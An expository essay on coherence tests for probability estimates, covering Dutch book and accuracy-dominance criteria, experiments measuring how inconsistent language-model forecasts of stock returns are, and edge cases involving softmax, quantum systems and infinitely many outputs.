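
### Testing forecasts before the outcome is known

Calculating the guaranteed profit requires only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events, so researchers can test forecasts about events that have not happened yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this with ten checks. For example, the probabilities of a question and its negation should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. Other checks test whether forecasts follow the rules for conditional probabilities.

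They measured violations with a different betting game. A logarithmic market maker pays a trader log p′ − log p for moving the price of an event from p to p′ if the event then happens. The violation is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee, which equals the largest guaranteed improvement in the total logarithmic score. For the pair (0.7, 0.5), it is 0.043. This measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than the linear program. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so the linear program assigns each a profit of 0.05, but their logarithmic violations are about 0.010 and 0.057.

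Paleka and colleagues counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, because a forecaster's answers always vary a little between runs. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of questions based on news articles.

Forecasters with fewer violations also tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation varied by check. For one check of conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions. There were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the relationship to better models doing well on both measures.

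ArbitrageForecaster was designed to improve a model's forecasts by removing inconsistencies. The program prompted the model with a set of related questions, replaced the answers with consistent ones, and returned the new answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the check the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

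This is consistent with the accuracy theorems, which guarantee an improvement only in the total error over all the related questions. If estimates of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" are revised to 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer turns out to be "yes", the total squared error falls, but the error on "yes" alone rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so someone who keeps only one of the revised estimates has no guarantee that it is more accurate than the original.

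A forecaster can pass many separate checks without making sensible forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes the checks for negation and paraphrase. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing a whole set of forecasts together with de Finetti's theorem instead. If the guaranteed profit is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers, and no further test of the same answers can find a violation of the probability axioms. Developers could also use the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced inconsistencies, although they had not targeted them.

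### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to forecasts of stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, but usually did not name the company. The model had to estimate the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

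There were four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. They can be combined into 14 events, such as "below −1" and "not below −1", not counting the impossible event and the certain one. The models answered each question in a separate session, without seeing the other questions or their earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar chose this format to resemble ordinary use, where different people ask related questions separately. They collected 365,100 answers across all versions of the experiment.

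Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. OpenAI released it before the first of the dates, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. The mean guaranteed profit from betting against it was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the models gave their estimates to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

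The other 14 models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B remained the most coherent of the 15. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.199, about a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. A forecaster who answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would allow a guaranteed profit of 0.25. The bets on the four separate ranges would cost the forecaster 2 in total and return 1, giving the other side a profit of 1 on 4 units staked.

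The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The task leaves little room for skill. Someone who gave each range a probability of 1/4, and added these up for the other events, would be perfectly coherent and would score 0.214 whatever the stock did, slightly better than the worst models.

The rankings by coherence and by accuracy were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would make their accuracy scores unreliable. This affects the coherence scores less, because a guaranteed profit is still a sign of inconsistent answers, and a model that remembered every outcome perfectly would be coherent.

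Guaranteed profit also distinguished more pairs of models than Brier scores did. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 had a difference in guaranteed profit whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, compared with 32 for Brier scores.

### What made forecasts less coherent

Questions that linked events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar showed it the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about the 16 combinations of ranges for the two stocks. Adding the questions about combinations raised the mean guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original experiment. Questions linking returns on different days also raised it.

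Part of such an increase could come from asking more questions, which can never reduce the guaranteed profit because the bettor can ignore the new ones. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of the same size, each with four questions about one stock's ranges and four about combinations with the other stock. In some sets, the four combinations together made up a single range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In others, each combination belonged to a different range, so this constraint did not apply. The guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher on average in the sets with the constraint. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.0021.

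The guaranteed profit also depended on the prompt, and adding useful information sometimes increased it. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit, but telling it to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgement increased the profit greatly. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a recent headline about the company raised it much more.

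Remarks that should not have affected the forecasts could raise incoherence by an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven remarks, and most caused statistically significant increases. The largest increase came after the user expressed optimism and guessed, admittedly without knowing much, that the probability was around 70%. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a significant effect, as did a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

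Mentioning a number could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. Suppose a model would otherwise give 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its complement, and a mention of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7. The answers become 0.34 and 0.7, which add up to 1.04 and allow a guaranteed profit of 0.02. The experiment does not establish whether the remarks worked this way.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistencies, reducing them to about the size of the rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but asking together about pairs of events with weaker logical connections made the answers less coherent. Averaging repeated answers to the same question helped only modestly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. The inconsistencies therefore came mainly from stable differences between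 answers to different questions rather than random variation.

In another version, Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years after the original date. The mean guaranteed profits were between 0.0070 and 0.0080. They could measure these profits immediately, years before anyone will know how accurate the forecasts were.

### What carries over to a model's own outputs

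These experiments concern stock returns and other events in the world, so they do not measure how coherent models' probability estimates about their own outputs are. The theorem and the linear program also apply to those estimates if all the questions concern the same prompt and sampling settings and the parser defines the possible outputs.

The earlier estimates were 0.95 for a response that contains Python code and 0.55 for one that contains any code. A bettor can sell the bet on Python, buy the bet on any code, and keep at least 0.40 on 2 units staked. The guaranteed profit is 0.20 per unit, so we can tell without running the prompt that at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.20 or more from the true output chance.

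The profits may differ in size when a model estimates the probabilities of its own outputs. Those probabilities depend on its weights and the sampler, whereas stock returns depend on a market the model has little information about. Its estimates might therefore be more coherent for its own outputs, unless it can't use the information in its weights and sampler. There is reason to ask related questions both separately and together, since GPT-OSS-120B's coherence changed so much between the two formats.

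In tests that add irrelevant remarks, the experimenter would have to put the remark in the request for an estimate and leave the prompt that the estimate is about unchanged. A comment about coffee has no effect on tomorrow's stock price, but it could change a model's response if it were part of that prompt.

Coherence tests don't require observed outcomes, but this is also less of an advantage for a model's estimates about its own outputs than for stock forecasts. A stock has only one return on a given day, but a researcher can usually run the same prompt hundreds of times and compare the estimates with the observed frequencies. Coherence tests remain useful for rare outputs, which may not appear in hundreds of runs. If a model gives a narrow kind of output a higher probability than a broader kind that includes it, a researcher can identify the mistake without sampling any outputs.

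Coherent estimates can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

### Is it irrational to be open to a sure loss?

Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit only as a measure of incoherence, since nobody can trade against the forecasts. The traditional Dutch book argument goes further and concludes that anyone open to a sure loss is irrational.

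One objection is that people can refuse to bet, and a language model that states a probability has usually not offered to bet on it. Hájek notes that anyone who goes to Venice could die a painful death there, which is hardly a reason to stay away. Likewise, the possibility of meeting a clever bettor may not be a reason to change one's estimates.

Hájek also pointed out that the forecaster could guarantee a profit by making the opposite trades. Someone with estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 could sell both bets for 1.20 and pay out only 1. If possible sure losses count against incoherence, it seems that possible sure gains should count in its favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek's solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then make sure gains too. Someone with estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 would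 buy both bets for a total of 0.90 and collect 1. But only incoherent people would accept bets that add up to a sure loss.

Other objections concern the link between estimates and prices. Someone may reject a large bet at a fair price because losing would be disastrous, or a tiny one because it isn't worth the trouble. Selling a bet can also be more attractive than buying it, because the seller receives money immediately and pays out later, if at all.

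Even the requirement to trade in both directions assumes some coherence. Selling a bet on "yes" for 0.7 has the same result as buying a bet on "no" for 0.3. A forecaster whose estimates are 0.7 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" values these equivalent trades differently. Brian Hedden has objected that the usual argument therefore assumes part of what it is supposed to prove, namely that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

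A Dutch book against someone who breaks the addition rule also requires several bets, and the argument assumes that anyone who would accept each bet separately should accept them all together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has four dollars and needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not four dollars on both. Bets can also interfere with each other. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. If she hates him betting on politics, placing the bet on Labour makes the bet on her mood less attractive.

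Expressing the payoffs in units of personal value instead of money would avoid the problem with the bus fare. But the usual definition of these units starts from rules for rational preferences, which already imply that a person's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, so the bets would add little to the argument.

A practical disadvantage need not be a fault in someone's beliefs. David Christensen imagined a police force that tortures everyone who violates the probability axioms. People would then have an excellent reason to obey the axioms, but that reason would have nothing to do with whether their beliefs were reasonable.

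### The book as a display of inconsistency

The usual reply is that the betting loss only illustrates an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on exactly how the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this reading, and Armendt described the inconsistency as giving two different evaluations to the same thing.

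The forecasts with a guaranteed profit of 0.01113 fit this description. The model gave the range from −1 to 1 a probability of 0.8167 as a whole, but its probabilities for the two halves added up to 0.7833. These estimates conflict even if the model never bets. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) compares such conflicts to logically inconsistent beliefs. Being more confident in P than in "P or Q" seems wrong in much the same way as believing P while disbelieving "P or Q".

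Susan Vineberg objects that incoherence does not always involve two evaluations. Someone who is less than certain of a mathematical theorem violates some versions of the probability axioms, but may have only one opinion about the theorem. Hájek asks whether failing to notice that two descriptions are equivalent is inconsistency or just ignorance of logic. The addition rule also remains a difficulty, because valuing two bets separately is the same as valuing them as a package only if their values add up.

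The difficulty about adding values does not arise for estimates of output chances, because they are meant to approximate chances that obey the addition rule whatever anyone thinks about packages of bets. If the estimates break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the largest error is at least as large as the guaranteed profit. This argument relies on the distance interpretation of the profit, so it doesn't require anyone to be willing to bet.

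A guaranteed betting profit does not settle whether the inconsistency is a fault in the model's reasoning. Christensen observed that someone could make a sure profit by betting against a husband and wife who disagree about probabilities, even if neither is irrational. A model that answers related questions in separate sessions may be more like the couple than like one person with conflicting beliefs. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role for each set of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews and Sarkar did this, and GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the questions together. It still gave conflicting answers in separate sessions, so users who asked one question at a time could get incoherent estimates.

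## Where do the two criteria agree, and where is the accuracy criterion weaker?

The accuracy criterion and the betting criterion agree on all estimates except those at the outer edge of the possible chances, where a bettor is sure to win something but has no guaranteed minimum. Steeger proved when these exceptions arise and found one in quantum mechanics. In theory, they also arise with language models, because softmax gives every token a probability above 0, but a user may still estimate a token's chance at exactly 0.

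### Sure losses with and without a minimum

In Steeger's version of the betting game, a contract costs its stake multiplied by the estimate and pays its stake multiplied by the true value. If a forecaster puts a model's chance of refusal at 0.5 and the true chance is 0.3, a contract with a one-dollar stake costs 50 cents and pays 30 cents. A Dutch book made of such contracts is strong if the forecaster loses more than some fixed positive amount in every possible case.

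In his early papers, de Finetti required people to avoid every Dutch book. In *Theory of Probability* he asked them to avoid only strong ones, arguing that eliminating a sure loss has no practical benefit if the loss can be arbitrarily small.

Steeger, building on de Finetti, shows that three conditions on estimates are equivalent: no rival dominates them, they lie in the closed convex hull of the possible assignments, and they are open to no strong Dutch book. The projection argument links the first two. Extending the proof of the converse Dutch book theorem to limits links the third. If a bettor's payoff exceeded some positive amount ε at every possible assignment, it would be at least ε throughout the closed convex hull. But the payoff at the estimates e themselves is 0, so if e is in the hull, there is no strong Dutch book against it. If e is outside the hull, the projection gives stakes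 that guarantee the bettor at least a fixed positive profit at every possible assignment.

This argument does not rule out an ordinary Dutch book. A payoff that is positive at every possible assignment is also positive at every weighted average of them, but it can be 0 at a limit of those averages. Estimates in the convex hull are therefore not open to any Dutch book, while estimates outside the closed convex hull are open to a strong one. The two criteria can disagree only about estimates that are in the closed convex hull but not in the convex hull itself.

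These results also hold for infinitely many chances, such as those of every possible output, because Steeger defines both criteria by finite tests. A rival dominates if, on some finite list of chances, it is closer in every case, and a Dutch book contains finitely many bets. Steeger proves that estimates lie in the closed convex hull exactly when they do so on every finite list.

### Which limits give a bettor an opening?

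Some of the added limits are safe from Dutch books. Suppose a service either answers "yes" every time or samples from "yes", "no" and "unsure" by softmax with unknown scores, so that all three chances are positive. A user estimates them at (1/2, 1/2, 0). No weighted average of the possible assignments gives these numbers, since the only assignment that rules out "unsure" is (1, 0, 0), but some averages come arbitrarily close. A bettor might buy contracts on "unsure" at a price of 0, but they would pay nothing if the service always answered "yes". To profit in that case too, the bettor would have to add bets that lose when "no" is almost certain, so there is no Dutch book.

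The estimates (0, 1, 0) are also a missing limit, and they do let the bettor guarantee a profit. The forecaster pays 1 for a contract that pays out the chance of "no", which is below 1 in every case.

Steeger calls a set of possible assignments "finitely convexly protected" if it has no openings of this sort. An opening exists if, for some finite list of the chances, a flat boundary (a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions) can pass through a limit missing from the convex hull while the entire hull lies strictly on one side. The two criteria coincide for all estimates exactly when no finite list has an opening. Jan Kühr and Daniele Mundici had already proved in 2007 that the criteria coincide if the possible assignments include all their limits on every finite list. Steeger's condition is weaker, and it is also necessary, because wherever it fails, some undominated estimates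 are open to a Dutch book.

The two criteria always agree on true-or-false events. A finite list of n events has at most 2ⁿ possible cases, and if the forecaster loses in all of them, the smallest loss is positive. Every Dutch book is therefore a strong one, which is why the distinction didn't matter in the classical arguments about degrees of belief. The same reasoning applies to the two coins and to a company with two versions of a model, because the number of possible assignments is finite.

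The criteria also agree for the toy model with scores 2, 1 and 0 if its user knows that the temperature is between 0.5 and 2 inclusive. The possible assignments then form a curve that includes both its endpoints, so their convex hull contains all its limit points. The criteria disagree if the user knows only that the temperature is above 0.

### Steeger's quantum example

Imagine a quantum system with infinitely many levels, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a detector that clicks with chance 1/i when the system is in level i. If a measurement would find the system in level i with chance wᵢ, the chance of a click is

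w₁ + w₂/2 + w₃/3 + …

The chances wᵢ add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive, which makes the chance of a click positive too. But that chance has no minimum across levels. It is 0.001 in level 1,000 and 0.000001 in level 1,000,000.

If the chance of an output is always positive but can be arbitrarily close to 0, an estimate of 0 is wrong in every case, and a forecaster who gives away contracts that pay an amount equal to the chance always loses money. But no other estimate dominates 0 in accuracy, because any positive estimate is further than 0 from the chance when the chance is less than half that estimate. For example, 0.001 is less accurate than 0 when the chance is below 0.0005.

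To complete the example, Steeger needs the estimate of 0 to fit with estimates for every other measurement on the system. Some mathematical states allow this. They resemble the limit of a system moving into higher and higher levels, and they give chance 0 to each level but chance 1 to the system being in some level. Their chances add up correctly over any finite number of levels, but not over all of them. Physicists call states whose chances do add up over all levels "normal". A reviewer of the paper conjectured that an undominated estimate in this setting is vulnerable to a Dutch book exactly when it comes from a state that isn't normal. Steeger left the question open.

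The disagreement disappears when the number of levels is finite. With 100 levels, for example, the chance of a click is at least 0.01, so an estimate of 0.01 is more accurate than 0 in every case. Steeger proves that the criteria agree for all finite-dimensional quantum systems.

Steeger concludes that defending every such state as a source of rational estimates requires the weaker criterion. This would not persuade anyone who thinks the limiting states should be excluded. Steeger cites an argument by Arageorgis, Earman and Ruetsche that only normal states are physically possible, because laboratories can reliably prepare normal states and neither of the usual ways quantum states change can turn a non-normal state into a normal one. Even on their view, the limiting states remain undominated as estimates, because they are limits of the possible states.

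A better defence is that an estimate is meant to be close to the true chance. The forecaster knows that 0 is not the true chance, just as someone holding one of the two coins knows that 1/2 is not. The bettor can exploit the estimate of 0 because it can only be too low, whereas 1/2 might be too high or too low. But the forecaster still doesn't know which higher number would be closer to the true chance.

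### A token with an estimate of exactly 0

The same situation arises with a language model, although this applies Steeger's definitions and is not one of Steeger's results. Suppose a sampler uses softmax at a temperature above 0, with exact arithmetic and no truncation, and the user doesn't know the scores. Every token then has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by d, the less likely one has a chance of 1/(1 + e^d) at temperature 1, which is about 0.000045 for d = 10, 2 × 10⁻⁹ for d = 20 and 2 × 10⁻²² for d = 50.

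A user who never sees the token in 500 draws might estimate its chance at 0. This estimate is undominated, for the same reason as in the quantum example. A bettor who can buy a contract on the chance at a price of 0 always profits, but the profit may be a billionth of a dollar or less on a one-dollar stake. Raising the stake doesn't guarantee a minimum profit, because the chance could be smaller still.

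Steeger's second way of estimating a chance, which moves an observed frequency to the nearest possible value, also fails here because no positive number is nearest to 0. Someone who insisted on avoiding all Dutch books would have to reject 0, but neither the observations nor the criterion would determine which positive number to use instead.

The toy model with an unknown temperature has two such edges. As the temperature falls, its chances approach (1, 0, 0), and a forecaster who adopts that limit as an estimate overpays for contracts on the top token at every temperature:

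| Temperature | Chance of the top token | Loss on a contract bought for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

As the temperature rises, each token's chance approaches 1/3. An estimate of 1/3 for the top token is always too low, by 0.0033 at a temperature of 100 and by less at higher temperatures. Both sets of estimates are undominated, and both are open to a Dutch book in which the loss is certain but can be arbitrarily small.

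These results depend on what the user knows about the sampler. If the user knows, for example, that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the temperature is 1 and no two scores differ by more than 30, then no token has a chance below about 10⁻¹⁸. An estimate of 0 then fails both criteria, because this lower bound is closer than 0 to every possible chance and guarantees the bettor a minimum profit. If truncation may have removed the token, its chance could be exactly 0, so an estimate of 0 passes both.

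| What the user knows | Is an estimate of 0 undominated? | Is it open to a Dutch book on the chance? |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is above 0, with no known minimum | Yes | Yes, but not a strong one |
| The chance is at least f, which is above 0 | No, f is always closer | Yes, with a profit of at least f per unit staked |
| The chance may be exactly 0 | Yes | No |

Rounding can have the same effect as truncation. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At T = 1, a token that scores 104 below the top one has a weight of e^(−104), which is less than half that number, so the computer rounds it to 0.

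The two criteria can disagree about softmax with unlimited precision, but they never disagree about a model that runs on a digital computer if the user knows its number format and a limit on its size. Only finitely many combinations of weights and settings fit within those limits, so there are finitely many possible assignments, and their convex hull contains all its limit points. Either the token's chance can be exactly 0, or it has a smallest possible value above 0.

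### Betting on the output, and strict coherence

A bet on the output itself leads to a different result. A forecaster who estimates 0 will sell, for nothing, a bet that pays 1 if the token appears. If the token doesn't appear, the forecaster loses nothing, so the bet is not a Dutch book and the estimate passes the betting criterion. But the forecaster risks losing 1 with no chance of winning anything. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on the M-Phi blog, calls the argument based on this kind of bet an "almost-Dutch Book" argument.

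Betting rates are strictly coherent if they allow no set of bets that could lose money but could not make any. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes this definition from the philosopher Abner Shimony. Shimony and John Kemeny showed in 1955 that probabilities are strictly coherent only if they obey the probability axioms and give every possible event a positive probability, a condition known as regularity.

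Bets on chances need a broader definition of strict coherence, because a chance can take any value from 0 to 1. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* supplies one and finds that the same condition characterises it. An estimate of 0 violates strict coherence in all three rows of the last table. In the third row, if truncation has removed the token, the forecaster breaks even, and if it hasn't, the forecaster loses. Only a user who knows that the token has been removed can estimate 0 without risking a loss with no chance of a gain.

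Strict coherence has some appeal as an extra standard, because anyone who averages over the possible chances, and gives some weight to the positive ones, will arrive at a positive estimate anyway. But it is too strong to apply to everything a model might do. For any whole number n, fewer than n mutually exclusive events can each have a probability above 1/n, so those with positive probability can be put in a numbered list. A model could in theory produce too many infinite token sequences to fit in such a list, so no probabilities can be strictly coherent about all of them.

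### The logarithmic score at the edge

The logarithmic score penalizes an estimate of 0 far more severely than squared error does. If the token appears, the penalty is minus the logarithm of 0, which is infinite, so the expected penalty is infinite whenever the token has any positive chance of appearing. An estimate of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.69 whatever the chance is, so it does better than 0 in all these cases.

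The choice of score therefore also matters at the edge. Under squared distance, 0 is undominated as an estimate of a chance that may be arbitrarily small, but under the expected logarithmic score almost any other number dominates it, and the chance dominance theorem can't hold there. If the token's chance is a billionth, preferring 0.5 to 0 seems perverse for someone who wants a close approximation. That preference makes more sense for someone who will multiply the estimates together, as one does with the probabilities of successive tokens, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

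In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe an opinion that has no best estimate under the logarithmic score. Applied to a token's chance, the example is someone who is certain that the chance is positive but also certain, for each positive number, that the chance is smaller than that number. The average chance under this opinion is 0. A positive estimate x has an average penalty of −ln(1 − x), which shrinks towards 0 as x does, but the penalty at x = 0 is infinite. Under squared error, the average penalty does not jump at 0, and 0 is the best estimate.

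Such an opinion is possible only if the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases need not add up to the probability of all of them together. The person gives probability 0 to each range of possible chances, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 up to 1/2, and so on without end, but gives probability 1 to all the ranges together.

### Infinitely many possible outputs

The same pattern can arise for whole outputs, because a language model has no mathematical limit on output length. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, which form a countably infinite set. Generation stops when the model draws a special end token.

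A model can have a positive chance of stopping at every step and still never stop. In an example from Du and colleagues, the chance of stopping at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1) for t = 0, 1, 2, .... It falls so quickly, from 0.5 to 0.27 to 0.12, that the process has only about a 70% chance of ever ending. If the successive chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of getting past n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, so the process is certain to end. Du and colleagues prove that models with the Transformer architecture, the basis of current large language models, end with probability 1.

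Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0 to each finite string and probability 1 to "the output ends". A tester who uses only finite tests can't fault these estimates as forecasts of the output, even though they look contradictory. For any finite list of strings the tester chooses, the model might produce a string that isn't on it. The estimates on the list are then all exactly right, so no rival forecaster is more accurate and no bettor makes a profit.

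Estimates of zero for every string are also undominated as estimates of the strings' chances, if any long list of strings might share the probability. When a million strings have a chance of a millionth each, the total squared error of these estimates is only 10⁻⁶, and spreading the probability over more strings reduces it further. But if softmax gives every string a positive chance, a single contract on the chance of any one string is enough for a Dutch book, although the guaranteed loss again has no minimum size.

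A bettor can also exploit the infinite list by buying a bet on every string. If each bet is priced at 0, the bettor pays nothing and collects 1 when the model stops. More generally, Schervish and colleagues show that if the estimates add up to some c less than 1, the seller of these bets is sure to lose 1 − c. Avoiding this loss requires countable additivity, which means that the probabilities add up correctly over infinite lists as well as finite ones.

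De Finetti rejected countable additivity as a requirement. According to Howson's *Beyond Finite Additivity*, he thought a Dutch book with infinitely many bets begs the question because it assumes that separately fair bets remain fair in an infinite package. He therefore limited his definition to finite sets of bets.

The infinite package of bets has no counterpart under the accuracy criterion. Schervish and colleagues add up the Brier scores for all the strings and find that the estimates of 0 are still undominated. Whatever string appears, the estimates of 0 have a total score of 1. A rival with estimates q₁, q₂, … has a total score of 1 − 2qᵢ + Σqⱼ² if string i appears. To score lower in every case, the rival needs every qᵢ to be more than half of Σqⱼ². But if that sum is finite, the estimates must shrink towards 0 further down the list, so they eventually fall below half the sum. For example,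 a rival that gives 0.01 to each of a hundred strings scores 0.99 if one of them appears and 1.01 if any other string does.

The two criteria differ because someone who accepts a Dutch book would do better by not betting, whereas a forecaster's score is compared only with the scores of other forecasts.

### Questions about length

For other infinite lists of events, the accuracy criterion can be stricter than coherence, which here means obeying the probability axioms for finite sums. Kelley proves in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* that the two criteria are equivalent when the events are the cells of an infinite partition, such as the individual strings. But for some overlapping events, estimates can be coherent and still be dominated.

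Kelley's examples use whole numbers, which can represent the number of tokens in a response. Consider the events "at most 0 tokens", "at most 1 token", "at most 2 tokens" and so on, with an estimate of 0 for each. These estimates are coherent, and they pass any test that uses finitely many of the events, because the response could be longer than every limit tested. If the response has 50 tokens, every event from "at most 50" onwards is true and adds 1 to the Brier score, so the total is infinite. The same happens at any other length. A rival set of estimates that gives probability 1 to a length of 200 tokens would be wrong about only 150 events if the response had 50 tokens, and its score is finite at any length.

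Countable additivity doesn't solve the problem. In Kelley's second example, the probability of at least N tokens is 1/√(N + 1), so it is 0.1 for 99 tokens and 0.01 for 9,999. These probabilities are countably additive, and a sampler could have them as its true output chances. But their total Brier score is infinite whatever the response's length, because the squared errors include the infinite sum of 1/(N + 1) over all the lengths the response didn't reach. The forecaster who is certain of 200 tokens always has a lower score.

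Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, regard this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that all coherent probabilities are reasonable and that nobody should have dominated ones. Limiting people to partitions would restore the equivalence but seems arbitrary. Adding all the logical combinations of the events makes matters worse, since the only coherent probabilities that then escape even weak dominance are those of someone who is certain of everything. (Weak dominance means that a rival is never less accurate and is sometimes more accurate.)

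The problem is more likely the way accuracy is measured. A measure that scores the true chances as less accurate than a confident guess about the length is a poor guide to estimating chances. If accuracy is instead measured against the chances themselves, the true chances have an error of 0 and nothing can dominate them. The second example also does not arise for a model whose chance of ending is at least some fixed δ > 0 at every step, because the probability of reaching N tokens is then at most (1 − δ)ᴺ, and the squares of these probabilities have a finite sum.

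Another remedy is to give later events less weight. Kelley reports a theorem by James Walsh for a Brier score that multiplies the error on the i-th event by 2⁻ⁱ. Under this score, estimates for any countable list of events are coherent exactly when they are undominated. The estimates of 0 for "at most N tokens" now have a finite score, which approaches 0 as the response gets longer, while any rival's score approaches a positive number. But the weights depend on the order of the list, which is arbitrary.

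*Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains* (Nielsen 2022) identifies a related weakness in the philosophical case for accuracy. De Finetti's Dutch book argument covers any set of events, but the best-known accuracy arguments cover only finite sets. Nielsen proves a more general theorem for measures of accuracy that meet certain conditions, but had trouble finding natural measures that meet them. One measure that meets them, suggested by Alex Pruss, judges coherent probabilities by their accuracy on only four events, built from two chosen possibilities. For a language model, that would mean choosing two strings and ignoring the rest.

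Conditional estimates can fail both criteria on an infinite list. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1/2 to a response in English, but is certain, for every particular length, that a response of that length would be in English. Schervish and colleagues use an example from Lester Dubins with this structure to show that such estimates can pass every finite test. The other 1/2 of the probability goes to responses in other languages that are longer than any length one can name.

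For each length, a bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on English at a price of 1, refunded if the response has another length. The bettor also buys a single bet on English from the forecaster at 0.5, with no refund condition. The forecaster then loses 0.5 whether or not the response is in English. The total Brier score is 0.25 if the response is in English and 1.25 if it isn't. Changing all the estimates to 0.75 lowers the score by 0.125 in both cases.

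In practice, a limit on response length removes all these cases. Andrews and Sarkar, for instance, allowed at most 8,192 tokens. With a limit there are only finitely many strings, so estimating 0 for every one of them breaks the ordinary addition rule.

### How large is the difference?

The sizes of the two kinds of failure are also closely related. The guaranteed profit per unit staked measures the distance to the nearest coherent estimates by the largest change to any one estimate, while the accuracy criterion uses Euclidean distance. For n events, writing ℓ for the guaranteed profit and D for the Euclidean distance,

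ℓ ≤ D ≤ √n · ℓ.

The first inequality holds because no single change is larger than the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The second holds because some coherent set of estimates can be reached by changing each of the n estimates by at most ℓ. The squares of those changes add up to at most nℓ², so the Euclidean distance to the nearest coherent set is at most √n · ℓ.

The estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 for "yes" and "no" reach the upper limit. The guaranteed profit is 0.1, and the distance is 0.141, √2 times the profit. If a single event is certain to happen and its estimate is 0.9, the profit and the distance are both 0.1.

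We can use the limits to draw conclusions about accuracy from a betting measurement. Andrews and Sarkar asked about 14 events for each stock-day, and √14 is about 3.74. GPT-OSS-120B's mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 therefore implies that its forecasts were, on average, between 0.0021 and 0.0077 from the nearest coherent ones. A set of 14 forecasts with a guaranteed profit of 0.2, about the average for Mistral Small 3.2, could be changed to reduce its total squared error by between 0.04 and 0.56 whatever the stock did. Per forecast, that is a guaranteed improvement of between 0.003 and 0.04 in the Brier score.

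Suppose a forecaster answers 0.5 to all 14 questions. The nearest coherent forecasts give each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4. This changes eight of the 14 answers by 0.25, which reduces the total squared error by 0.5, or 0.036 per forecast. The Brier score therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.214, whatever the outcome.

The two measures can differ enormously when there are very many events. Suppose a model always writes exactly 100 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts. Someone who gives each text probability 0, but gives probability 1 to the model's writing one of them, is open to a strong Dutch book. The guaranteed profit is 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ per unit staked, and the Euclidean distance is 10⁻²³⁵. The estimates fail both criteria, but neither failure is large enough to matter.

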